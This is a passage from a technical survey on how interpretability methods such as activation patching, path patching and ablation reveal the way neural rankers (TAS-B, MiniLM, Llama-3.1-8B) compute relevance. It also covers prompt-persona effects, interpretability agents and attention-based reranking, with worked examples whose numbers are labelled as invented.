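They first patched the residual stream at one token position at a time. In the early layers, the effect came from the added word and its earlier occurrences. In the last two layers, it came mainly from the CLS token. They then patched the 72 attention heads separately, and heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). Patching these four reproduced at least the full effect of the added word, and ablating them clearly reduced performance. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word mostly attends to other copies of itself. The four heads had a large effect on the top 10% of documents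 for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%, so they seem to strengthen an existing match more than they create one.

### What the reproductions found

Two groups repeated the experiment. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) used the original dataset. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, van Marken and Petcu (2025) corrected a mistake in the original code, which had put the filler word in the wrong place.

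| Test | Savolainen and colleagues | van Marken and Petcu |
|---|---|---|
| Does the effect move to CLS in the late layers? | Yes | Yes |
| Which heads stand out when the word is at the end? | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 |
| What happens when the word is at the start? | Most heads near zero; three of the four have the lowest values | The three heads have a negative effect |

A misplaced filler shifts the words after it, so a patch can put one word's activation where another's should be. With the filler in the right place, head 3.8 was no longer among the heads identified, and the added word mattered more than the earlier occurrences. The mistake may have carried over to the first reproduction with the dataset, which would explain why that reproduction found all four heads again.

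The result for words at the start is a bigger problem, because a head that counts occurrences should help wherever the extra word appears. These heads help when it comes last but have no effect or hurt when it comes first. Savolainen and colleagues also found no prominent heads for Spanish, Chinese, or document length, although the effects still reached the CLS token. The replicated findings are therefore the general route to CLS and three heads that matter for English words at the end of a document.

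Chen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, replacing every occurrence of a query word with the filler, and found no important heads. Van Marken and Petcu left this test out after finding that the chosen word appeared in only about 10% of the documents. In most pairs, the two documents were therefore identical, and the denominator of the impact formula was zero.

They also found that adding another copy of the word lowered the score in about 8% of pairs when the document already had one extra copy, and in 39% when it had ten. They removed these pairs before patching, so their later results describe only the cases in which TAS-B follows the axiom.

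### Path patching

Activation patching measures the total effect of a component, including its effects through later components. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B and C. B passes on what it receives, and C adds A's output to twice B's output. If A's output rises from 0 to 1, C's rises by 3, of which 1 comes directly from A and 2 come through B. Patching A gives the total of 3 but doesn't separate these two parts.

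Path patching measures a single route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that worked out the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, used it to find which heads pass information to which. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended it to tests of whole sets of routes. For one sender and one receiver, it takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the baseline input and save the activations.
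2. Run it on the perturbed input and save the activations.
3. Run it on the baseline input, patch in the sender's activation from the second pass, and freeze the other components at their baseline values. Let only the receiver respond, and save its new activation.
4. Run it on the baseline input once more, patch in the receiver's new activation, let everything after it respond, and record the score.

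In the example, the third pass holds B at 0, so C rises by only 1, which is the direct effect of A on C. Which effects count as direct depends on what is frozen. The GPT-2 study froze the other attention heads but recomputed the MLPs, so a "direct" route there could still pass through an MLP.

To trace a whole circuit, one starts with the final score as the receiver and looks for the heads that affect it directly. Those heads become the next receivers, and the search continues back towards the input.

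The first two passes can be reused for every sender and receiver, but the last two must be repeated for each pair, and the number of pairs grows quickly with model size. Attribution patching takes less computation. It estimates the effects from gradients and, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of such methods, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Vast and colleagues warn that the approximation can miss important components.

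### Three groups of heads in MiniLM

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, used path patching on MiniLM. This is the later version of the study whose linear formulas were compared with BM25 above, and it appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The researchers matched parts of BM25 to axioms and made a set of altered documents for each:

| Part of BM25 | Change to the document | Example |
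|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | Add a query word | "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Quebec." |
| Term frequency, extended to meaning | Add a related word | "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Toronto." |
| Saturation (k₁) | Replace pronouns with the query word, one at a time | "Quebec is in Canada. It is fun." |
| Length correction (b) | Add sentences on other subjects | "Quebec is in Canada. Road not taken is written by Frost." |

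They traced the circuit with the first two sets, using 2,000 random pairs. Four heads in layer 10 (10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10) had the largest direct effects on the score. In these heads, the CLS token attends to the query tokens, so information about how well the document matches must have reached those tokens by layer 10. Head 10.1 attends mostly to the rarest query words, 10.10 to the most common ones, and the other two to words in between. On average, attention in the four heads has a correlation of 0.67 with the words' IDF.

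In two heads just before them, 8.10 and 9.11, all the query tokens attend to the one or two rarest words in the query, which spreads the match signal of those words to the other tokens. BM25 has no such step because it scores each query word separately.

The match signal comes from 13 heads: 0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.9 in the early layers, 5.7, 5.9, 6.3, 6.5 and 7.9 in the middle ones, and 8.0, 8.1 and 8.8 in layer 8. In these heads, a query token attends strongly to copies of the same word in the document and more weakly to related words. For the query "Where is Wellesley", the token "Wellesley" attends to "Wellesley" in the document and a little to "college". Attention in the 13 heads has an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of the two words' vectors, compared with 0.13 in other heads. Lu and colleagues add up a query token's attention to all the document tokens in one head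 and call the result a matching score. It acts as a soft term frequency, in which a related word counts as part of an occurrence. Patching showed that these heads take their input mainly from the word embeddings, so the signal was traced no further back.

Vast and colleagues studied the same model without patching, which provides an independent check. They compared each head's attention between query and passage for relevant and random passages, using four years of TREC Deep Learning data and six other collections. In MiniLM, heads 4.9 and 7.9 stood out, and both are among the 13. They also trained masks that block as much attention as possible without hurting the rankings. The remaining attention went mostly towards the query tokens in layers 8 and 9, then from the query tokens to CLS in the last few layers. This fits the route Lu and colleagues describe.

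### Saturation and document length

Lu and colleagues report that attention to a query word jumps at its first occurrence in the document and then levels off, much as BM25's term-frequency fraction does. The way attention works makes this almost inevitable. A token's attention weights must sum to 1. Let w be the weight of one matching word before this scaling and R the combined weight of all other tokens. If the document contains n copies of the word, their share of the attention is

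$$\frac{nw}{nw+R}=\frac{n}{n+R/w}$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is BM25's fraction with R/w in place of k₁. If w is 2 and R is 1, one copy gets 0.67 of the attention, two get 0.80 and three get 0.86. Any head that attends to matching words will show some saturation, so the finding is weak evidence that training taught MiniLM this particular feature of BM25.

The evidence on length is weaker still. Extra irrelevant words increase R, which should reduce a matching word's share, as BM25's length correction would. The main text of *Pathway to Relevance* says that adding irrelevant sentences lowers attention. But its appendix says that attention rises, whether or not the words match, and the accompanying graph also shows a rise. MiniLM's relevance score still falls, so something in the model penalises irrelevant text, but the heads' attention alone doesn't account for it.

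### IDF in the embedding matrix

BM25 also needs the rarity of each word. Lu and colleagues looked for it in MiniLM's embedding matrix, which has one row for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

$$W_E=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each u is a list with one number per token, each v is a direction in the embedding space, and σ is the size of that part. The first list, u₀, has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so rare words tend to have low values. It accounts for about half of the variation in IDF (r² = 0.51).

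To test whether the model uses these numbers, the researchers edited them. For the query "computer science department number", one document was "computer computer computer" and the other was "science science science". They changed the u₀ value of "computer" to make the word seem rarer. Averaged over many queries, this kind of edit raised the score of the document that repeated the edited word more than the score of the other document. The opposite edit lowered its score. Both trends reversed slightly at some edit strengths. In head 10.1, attention from CLS to the edited word rose and fell with the edit.

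This is good causal evidence that the direction affects how much a word counts. It is less clear that the direction acts only as a measure of rarity. The edit changes the word's vector in both the query and the document, by a factor of up to 40, so it could also affect how strongly the 13 heads match the two copies. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between u₀ and the matching scores, which is some evidence that rarity and matching are separate.

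The edit may help keep offensive words from raising a document's score. The researchers collected 17,537 cases in which inserting an offensive word into a document raised its score considerably. Reducing the word's importance put the altered document below the original in 80% of these cases. A large edit lowered the ranker's NDCG by only 1.4%.

### The formula, with a worked example

Lu and colleagues combine these pieces into one formula. For a query with N tokens, let rᵢ be the rarity of token i, which is its u₀ value with the sign reversed. Let mᵢₖ be its matching score in head k. Then

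$$\hat{s}=c_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i r_i+b_i M_i+c_i r_i M_i\right),\qquad M_i=\sum_{k=1}^{13}\alpha_k m_{ik}$$

The product rᵢMᵢ corresponds to IDF times term frequency in BM25. Linear regression fits the coefficients to make ŝ as close as possible to MiniLM's score.

Take the query "flea cycle" again, with the two documents from the BM25 example and a third that contains neither word:

- A: "The life cycle of the flea has four distinct stages"
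- B: "Flea collars, flea combs, flea powder"
- C: "How a parasite grows from egg to adult"

All the numbers below are invented. To keep the sum short, the example uses one head instead of 13 and the same coefficients for both query words: c₀ = −5, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 10. The rarity is 0.6 for "flea" and 0.3 for "cycle", roughly in proportion to their IDF values. An exact match gets 0.67 for one copy and 0.86 for three, as in the attention example. The related words in C get 0.30 and 0.25, and "cycle" gets 0.05 in B.

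| Document | M for "flea" | M for "cycle" | 2 × sum of M | 10 × sum of rM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.68 | 6.03 | 4.61 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 5.31 | 3.03 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 2.55 | −0.45 |

The score is the sum of the two middle results, plus 0.9 for the rarity terms, minus 5. The 0.9 is the same for every document, so it can't affect the order. Document A now comes first because the third "flea" adds so little. BM25 would give C a score of zero, the same as a page about tax law, but the soft matches lift C above that page.

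The real formula assigns its coefficients to positions in the query, so "flea cycle" and "cycle flea" can get different scores for the same document even if the matching scores stay the same. BM25 ignores word order. Fitting the formula by linear regression probably requires separate coefficients for each head at each position. That would make 27 coefficients per query token, or 594 for a 22-token query, compared with two free parameters in BM25.

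### How well the formula predicts MiniLM

Lu and colleagues first fitted the formula to MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens. On held-out data, its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with MiniLM's, compared with 0.42 for BM25 with tuned parameters. The second test used 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 BEIR datasets, with queries of 1 to 22 tokens, and gave the median Pearson correlation of 0.84 reported earlier.

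This test shows that the same kind of formula works on other subjects, but not that coefficients from web queries would work on medical or financial ones. The researchers present it as a check on datasets that the formula had not seen, but they fitted new coefficients on 80% of that data, with a separate regression for each query length.

The Pearson correlation of 0.84 also seems to pool many queries. With random inputs, the Pearson correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.015, about what chance would produce in groups of several thousand pairs. Lists of ten would give about 0.33. Part of the 0.84 may therefore come from predicting which queries get high scores overall, and the rarity terms could help with that. The Spearman correlations vary much more with random inputs (0.38), so they were probably computed separately on each query's short list. The median Spearman correlation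 of 0.76 better measures how well the formula reproduces MiniLM's order.

A harder comparison is missing. The random baseline uses random numbers as inputs, and almost any real measurement would beat it. Fitting the same regression to the attention of 13 other heads would show how much the result depends on having found the right heads.

### What "88.4% alignment" measures

Lu and colleagues also report that the formula has an 88.4% alignment with MiniLM's effectiveness on NDCG@10. This is roughly the formula's mean NDCG divided by MiniLM's (0.451/0.510), so it compares their accuracy rather than how they order documents. The same calculation gives 103% for BM25 and 69% for random inputs.

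Two rankers can have an alignment of 100% and still disagree on the order of most document pairs. Suppose documents P and Q are equally relevant, and X and Y are irrelevant. One ranker orders them P, X, Q, Y and the other Q, Y, P, X. Both have relevant documents at ranks one and three, so their NDCG is identical. But they order four of the six pairs differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.33.

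The NDCG figures are still useful for judging the formula as a ranker. MiniLM scores 0.160 above random inputs and the formula scores 0.101 above them, so the formula keeps about 63% of the gain. On these lists of ten, anyone who wanted a simple and accurate ranker would do better to keep BM25's order.

### Changes between the two versions

The first version of the study (*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*) and the EMNLP paper report the same results on the 12 datasets, but some of the evidence for the circuit changed between them.

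| | First version | EMNLP version |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same heads affect the score for exact and related words? (correlation) | 0.9996 | 0.99 |
| Do the same heads feed layer 10 for exact and related words? (correlation) | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Matching heads with traced inputs | 3 | At least 10 |
| Attention when irrelevant text is added | Rises | Falls in the main text, rises in the appendix |
| Correlation of u₀ with the matching scores | Not reported | 0.14 |

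The fall from 1.0 to 0.83 matters most. MiniLM still seems to handle exact and related words in much the same way, but the first version made it look as if it handled them identically.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula can't replace MiniLM because it needs the model's own attention values. Turning it into a usable ranker would require replacing those values with something that takes less compute, such as a table of word similarities, and measuring the loss in accuracy. Lu and colleagues did not try this.

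They also left the MLPs out of the formula, although these hold about 14 million of MiniLM's 33 million parameters. Vast and colleagues ranked components by importance with a gradient-based method and found that attention heads were over-represented near the top, which makes the omission less serious. But they also found important MLP neurons spread over many layers. Ablating the 13 matching heads shows that MiniLM needs them, but Lu and colleagues don't report testing whether their 19 heads are enough without the other 125.

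MiniLM may even work partly by looking for signs that a document is irrelevant. Vast and colleagues blocked all attention except from the CLS token to itself, then gradually strengthened that attention. The predicted relevance rose with it (correlation 0.92), although the passage had nothing to do with the query. If the model only added up evidence of relevance, the score should have stayed near zero. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used a single query and passage.

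It is also uncertain whether other rankers work like MiniLM. Vast and colleagues also studied two versions of monoBERT, with about 110 million and 340 million parameters. Both have heads that match query words with document words, but their CLS tokens collect information from the document as well as the query, and the larger version does so over more layers. Their most important components also change more from one dataset to another than MiniLM's, so a formula with a fixed set of heads would probably fit them less well. Both versions are still far smaller than RankLLaMA.

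## Tracing relevance in rankers with billions of parameters

Llama-3.1-8B has about 240 times as many parameters as MiniLM, and Meta trained it as a general assistant, not as a ranker. Liu and colleagues used activation patching to find where this model judges relevance, without training it further. In a pointwise prompt, they asked the model whether a document answers a query. In a pairwise prompt, they asked whether the first of two documents is more relevant than the second. The model answers both with "yes" or "no".

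### Swapping whole documents

Liu and colleagues swapped whole documents because editing a word or two rarely changes whether a document is relevant. For each of 100 MS MARCO queries, they took a passage that assessors had marked as relevant and an irrelevant one from BM25's top 100. In the pointwise test, the clean prompt contains the relevant passage and the corrupted prompt contains the irrelevant one. In the pairwise test, both prompts contain the same two passages in opposite orders.

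The document comes before the query in these prompts, and the instruction comes last. In Llama, a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so nothing the model computes at the document's tokens can depend on the query. The model has to compare the two texts at the query's tokens or later. RankLLaMA's input has the query first, so its comparison must happen at the document's tokens or at the end marker, and the heads that matter could well be different from those in the prompted model.

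To measure a patch's effect, Liu and colleagues used the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. The logit difference is

$$\text{LD}=\text{logit}(\text{yes})-\text{logit}(\text{no})$$

The normalised indirect effect is the impact measure from the TAS-B experiments, computed with the logit difference instead of the relevance score.

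Here is an example with invented logits. The last column is the usual pointwise ranking score.

| Run | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | LD | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Corrupted | 16.5 | 18.5 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Patched | 17.6 | 17.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The logit differences for the two prompts are 6.0 apart, and the patch raises the logit difference by 2.1, so the indirect effect is 2.1/6.0 = 0.35. In this case, the increase is just enough to change the answer from "no" to "yes". The ranking score increases with the logit difference, so a patch that changes one changes the other.

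### From the document to the answer

Patching the document's tokens has the largest effect in the early layers, especially in the MLPs. With the pairwise prompt, the MLP in layer 0 alone has an effect of 0.64. For the query and instruction tokens, the effects are largest in the middle layers, where attention matters more than the MLPs. From layer 15 onward (the layers are numbered 0 to 31), the effects at all these tokens approach zero and the effects at the last token grow. Attention in layer 15 has an effect of 0.35 at the last token with the pointwise prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers take in the content of the texts, middle layers process it according to the instructions, and later layers produce the answer.

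The experiment's design determines the two ends of this sequence. Replacing everything at the document's tokens before layer 0 would turn the corrupted prompt into the clean one, with an effect of exactly 1. Replacing everything at the last token after layer 31 would also give 1, because the model reads its answer from there. The informative findings are that the change happens around the middle of the network and that the query and instruction tokens are involved along the way.

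All but two of the 1,024 attention heads have an effect near zero at the last token. The exceptions are L15H4 (layer 15, head 4) and L31H1. Converting L31H1's output directly into scores for each possible token put "yes" or "no" at the top, so this head probably helps produce the answer. The same test on L15H4 gave seemingly random tokens, which suggests that later layers have to process its output.

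The heads with the largest effects at the query's tokens are L8H11, L10H1 and L10H2. Liu and colleagues also patched only the attention from the query to the document. Across heads, the effect of this patch correlated with the effect of patching the head's whole output, at 0.65 for pointwise prompts and 0.82 for pairwise ones. These heads therefore seem to work at least partly by comparing the query with the document. But even the strongest has an effect of only about 0.1, perhaps because the computation is spread across many components.

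### Pointwise and pairwise prompts

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt by ranking the layers by their effect under each, then using rank-biased overlap to measure how well the rankings agreed. The overlap for attention was above 0.5 at every position except the document's tokens. The overlap for the MLPs was close to 0.8 at the last token and lower elsewhere. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of a universal mechanism for assessing relevance.

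The chosen setting (p = 0.7) gives most of the weight to the first few places. Two random rankings of 32 layers would have an overlap of about 0.10. Two rankings that agree on the top layer but share nothing else until far down the list would have an overlap of 0.52. An overlap just above 0.5 may therefore reflect only agreement on the most important layer.

The shared answer format also makes the late layers look more alike. In a pilot test where the model answered "document A" or "document B", the early layers gave similar results, but the late layers differed considerably at the last token. The evidence for a common mechanism is stronger for how the model reads the texts than for how it produces the answer.

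The general sequence also appeared with queries from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In those two models, attention in layer 0 also had a large effect at the document's tokens, and the effects at the query's tokens were smaller.

### Ablating the heads

Liu and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages over the same query's documents, which removes whatever those heads contribute to telling the documents apart. They tested the model on judging single passages and pairs, and on reranking BM25's top 20 documents for the DL19 queries. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases the model finds, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

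| Ablated heads | F1, pointwise | F1, pairwise | NDCG@10, pointwise | NDCG@10, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Top 20 at document tokens | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at query tokens | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at instruction tokens | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
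| All four groups (80 heads) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

BM25's ranking has an NDCG@10 of 0.51, so ablating fewer than 8% of the heads removes the model's entire gain over BM25. Ablating 80 random heads lowers NDCG@10 by at most 0.02. The reranking results are stronger evidence than the judgment test, which used the same MS MARCO data that the researchers had used to choose the heads.

Liu and colleagues may overstate the effect on reranking when they say that the ablated model has completely lost its effectiveness. A ranker with no information about relevance would shuffle BM25's results and probably score below 0.51, so the remaining 944 heads may still carry some relevance signal.

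It is also unclear how many of the 80 heads have anything to do with relevance. Ablating the group at the last token does the most damage, but heads there, such as L31H1, help to write "yes" or "no", so ablating them might hurt the model on any yes/no question. Random heads are a weak control, since most heads have almost no effect on the answer. A better control would be to ask the ablated model yes/no questions about arithmetic or geography.

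Ablating the top 20 heads at the document's tokens did hardly more harm than ablating 80 random heads. Liu and colleagues attribute this to backup components that hold the same information. A simpler explanation may be that they left every MLP intact, and the MLPs had the largest effects at those tokens. If backup heads are responsible, their outputs should change when the main heads are ablated, which one could measure.

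### Comparison with MiniLM

Lu and colleagues had a smaller model and a narrower question, and they got much further.

| | MiniLM | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank | On MS MARCO | None specifically |
| Change used to trace the signal | One added word | A different document |
| Effect measured | Direct, from one component to another | Total, on the answer |
| Examples | Drawn from 10,000 query-document pairs | 100 queries per dataset |
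| Heads that compare query and document | 13, in layers 0 to 8 of 0 to 11 | L8H11, L10H1, L10H2 and others with small effects |
| Where the score forms | CLS token, layer 10 | Last token, from layer 15 |
| What the heads compute | Soft term frequency, weighted by rarity | Unknown |
| MLPs | Left out of the formula | Large effects at the document's tokens |
| Formula for the score | Yes, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.76 | None |

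In both models, information seems to pass from the document to the query's tokens and then to the token that determines the score. But in Llama, information can also pass directly from the document to the last token, and the patches don't separate these two routes. Path patching could separate them, though it would require far more runs.

Swapping whole documents is the main reason for the lack of a formula. When Lu and colleagues added "Quebec" to a passage, they knew what the affected heads were responding to. A head that responds to a new document could be reacting to matching words, a different subject or the presence of an answer. Experiments with one added word would also work on Llama and would show whether L8H11 and its neighbours compute anything like term frequency. Llama may respond weakly to a single word, but that would still be informative.

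Liu and colleagues never ran the model with only the selected heads active, and they acknowledge that they can't claim their components are sufficient or that the set is as small as possible. They studied how the model handles the task, but not the knowledge a judgment may require, such as which company makes the iPhone. Their short passages were either relevant or irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't show how the model orders two relevant passages, which is much of what rankers are used for.

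The sample could have been larger, because patching every head at one position for 100 queries takes 102,400 runs, or about an hour and a half at 20 runs a second.

### How a persona changes the ranking

A general language model's ranking depends on the wording of the prompt, a problem that MiniLM doesn't have. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) traced the influence of personas through Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts began with a persona such as "You are a capable search assistant that can rank passages correctly". They changed the adjective, the modal verb and the adverb to make 300 positive personas and 300 negative ones, which used words such as "clumsy" and "wrongly".

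NDCG@10 on DL19 ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 with negative personas, depending on those three words. Positive personas gave more consistent results. In pointwise ranking, positive personas did better than the prompt without a persona, and negative ones did worse. In pairwise ranking, some negative personas did as well as positive ones or better.

With a score as low as 0.094, the model was probably still detecting relevant passages but ranking them near the bottom, since a ranker that ignored relevance would place some in the top ten by chance. If so, "wrongly" works as an instruction to reverse the order. Sorting the passages by the same scores in the opposite direction would be an easy check.

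The patching results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues copied activations from runs with a positive persona into runs with a negative one, leaving the query and document unchanged. The persona's influence appeared first at its own tokens in the early layers, then moderately at the instruction's tokens in the middle layers, and finally at the last token. Patching the query's or document's tokens had almost no effect, even though they came after the persona in the prompt and could have picked up its signal. Llama appears to process the query and document in much the same way under either persona but use the result differently.

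Single heads again had small effects. The largest at the last token were 0.124 for L14H24 and 0.091 for L13H23. Both heads are in the two layers before layer 15, where Liu and colleagues found the strongest effect of attention, but neither is among the heads they name. Ablating even one of the leading heads could change the rankings considerably, especially with negative personas. Of the three words, the adverb had the most influence and the modal verb the least. Mistral, Qwen and the Natural Questions data gave broadly similar results, although in Qwen the persona began to affect the instruction's tokens only around layer 20.

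### One ranking function or one per prompt

Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affect rankings. In *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied how a prompt's parts and wording affect language models that rank without further training. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that such rankers are highly sensitive to wording. They also report an earlier finding that the prompt can matter more than the choice between pointwise and pairwise ranking.

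Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, collected prompts from 15 researchers and 15 language models and used 72 of the prompts to label documents. They measured the labels' agreement with human assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For yes/no judgments by GPT-4o, the mean kappa was 0.434 for prompts written by language models (standard deviation about 0.05) and 0.270 for prompts written by people (standard deviation about 0.31).

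GPT-4o was the steadiest of Arabzadeh and Clarke's three judges when it compared two passages using prompts written by language models, where its agreement barely varied. They describe it as the steadiest judge, but with prompts written by people, it varied more than the much smaller Llama and Mistral models on both yes/no and pairwise judgments. This wide spread suggests that a few prompts failed badly while the rest worked.

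In practice, changing a general language model's prompt creates a new ranker, so an explanation or simplified copy applies only to the prompt it was made for. The persona study offers some evidence that these rankers share most of their internal computation, but it covers only one kind of prompt change. A prompt that redefines relevance might also change how the model processes the texts. Fine-tuned rankers such as RankLLaMA largely avoid the problem because they always use the same input format.

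### Leaving the explanation to agents

Liu and colleagues found heads that matter but could say little about what most of them do. Working that out by hand is slow, so several groups have tried using agents, which are language models that plan experiments, run code and revise hypotheses based on the results.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested language model agents on 84 small transformers with 163 components of known function. The functions were known because other researchers had trained these networks to follow short programs for tasks such as counting or sorting. The agent receives the circuit, observes one component at a time, proposes what that component does, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. It gets up to three attempts per component.

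| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of component | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

There are only five types of component, and always guessing the most common one would be right 44% of the time, so the descriptions are a harder test. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed. Newer models will probably write code that fails less often.

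Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the overall task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four other cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. So a correct answer is poor evidence that an agent has tested its explanation.

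They then tried ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions as correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small networks, but here its descriptions often presented signals that only correlated with the answer as causes of it.

Comparing agents' explanations with published ones has its own problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits, the largest with 64 heads in LLaMA-7B. Its explanations came fairly close to the experts', but so did the same model's when it was given a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Claude could also recite the roles of the heads in the GPT-2 name circuit from memory. But it didn't rely on memory alone, since its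 accuracy fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results.

Published explanations can also be wrong. Researchers had labeled one head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

Finding the circuit automatically is a separate task, and tests of new methods still use small models. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) searches for important components and at the same time sorts them into two roles, passing information on and transforming it. With only these roles, the method couldn't tell a head that matches words from one that weighs their rarity. The largest model tested has 1.7 billion parameters, and the tasks are completing names and acronyms.

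*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious system, a group of agents that covers the whole process by proposing a hypothesis, running experiments, checking them and trying again. Given only the main claims of 16 papers on how AI models work, the agents had to design and run their own tests. Human experts rated the reliability of the agents' work at 83 to 92%, depending on the aspect, which was about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. These ratings cover the soundness of the procedure and reporting, not the share of claims reproduced.

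Mechanist also found an attention head that helps a 1-billion-parameter model report what someone else believes. Removing that head cut the model's accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34. Mechanist's developers still recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

None of these agents has analyzed a ranker. Liu and colleagues' 80 heads would be a good test because there is no published account of their functions that a model could remember. Haklay and colleagues' agent needed an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, so 80 heads would take about 1,100. Checking the answers would be harder, because nobody knows what these heads actually do. One check would be to have the agent predict how removing a given head changes the ranking of new documents, then remove the head and compare the results.

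## Reducing a ranker to the heads and layers that do the ranking

Ablation removes heads to find out what a ranker loses. Researchers can also ignore the model's answer and test whether attention from only a few heads is enough to rank documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention from eight of the 1,024 heads ranks documents slightly better than attention from all of them, and all eight are in the lower half of the layers.

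### Ranking by attention

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, introduced the method behind this result, in-context re-ranking (ICR). It puts all the candidates in one prompt, followed by the query, so that the query's tokens can attend to every document. The model reads the prompt but writes nothing. A document's score is the attention it receives from the query, minus the attention it receives when "N/A" replaces the query:

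$$m_h(d,q)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{j\in d}a^h_{t\to j},\qquad s(d)=\sum_h\left[m_h(d,q)-m_h(d,\text{N/A})\right]$$

Here a is the attention weight in head h from query token t to document token j, and |q| is the number of query tokens. The method drops any document token whose corrected value is more than two standard deviations below the document's average, then adds up the values of the rest.

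Take the query "flea cycle" again, with document A on the life cycle of the flea and document B listing flea products. The numbers are invented and cover a single head:

| Attention | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| From "flea" | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| From "cycle" | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Average over the query | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| From "N/A" | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Without the subtraction, B would come first, because attention tends to collect on punctuation whatever the query is, and B has two commas in six words. In *Where Relevance Emerges* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), leaving out the subtraction lowered NDCG@10 on eight test sets from 45.3 to 39.3 for a version of ICR that uses only Llama's middle layers. NDCG values here and below are multiplied by 100.

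ICR needs only two runs of the model per query, and the second can reuse the first run's computation on the documents. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averages 49.1 on 11 test sets. BM25's order scores 40.1, and RankGPT, in which the same model writes out an order in sliding windows, scores 48.6. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su also report an average that gives more weight to test sets with more queries, on which ICR's gain over RankGPT is much larger, at 8.4 points. Much of that gain comes from FEVER, a set of factual claims, where ICR scores 84.5 and RankGPT 66.7. On DL20, RankGPT scores higher, at 63.9 to ICR's 51.9.

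The method also works best when it compares the whole list at once. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues found that with 100 candidates in one prompt, ICR scored 45.7 and a written order scored 42.8. With windows of 20 candidates, ICR fell to 43.5 and the written order rose to 45.3.

Each query token's attention weights sum to 1, and Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su argue that this prevents a bias towards long documents. But a long document has more tokens that can receive that attention. Tran, Li and colleagues tested for this bias in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), using more than 4,000 queries whose relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. Without the "N/A" correction, ICR with Llama scored the relevant document higher in only 31% of cases. The correction raised this to 59%, so it reduces the bias considerably but doesn't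 remove it.

### Choosing the heads

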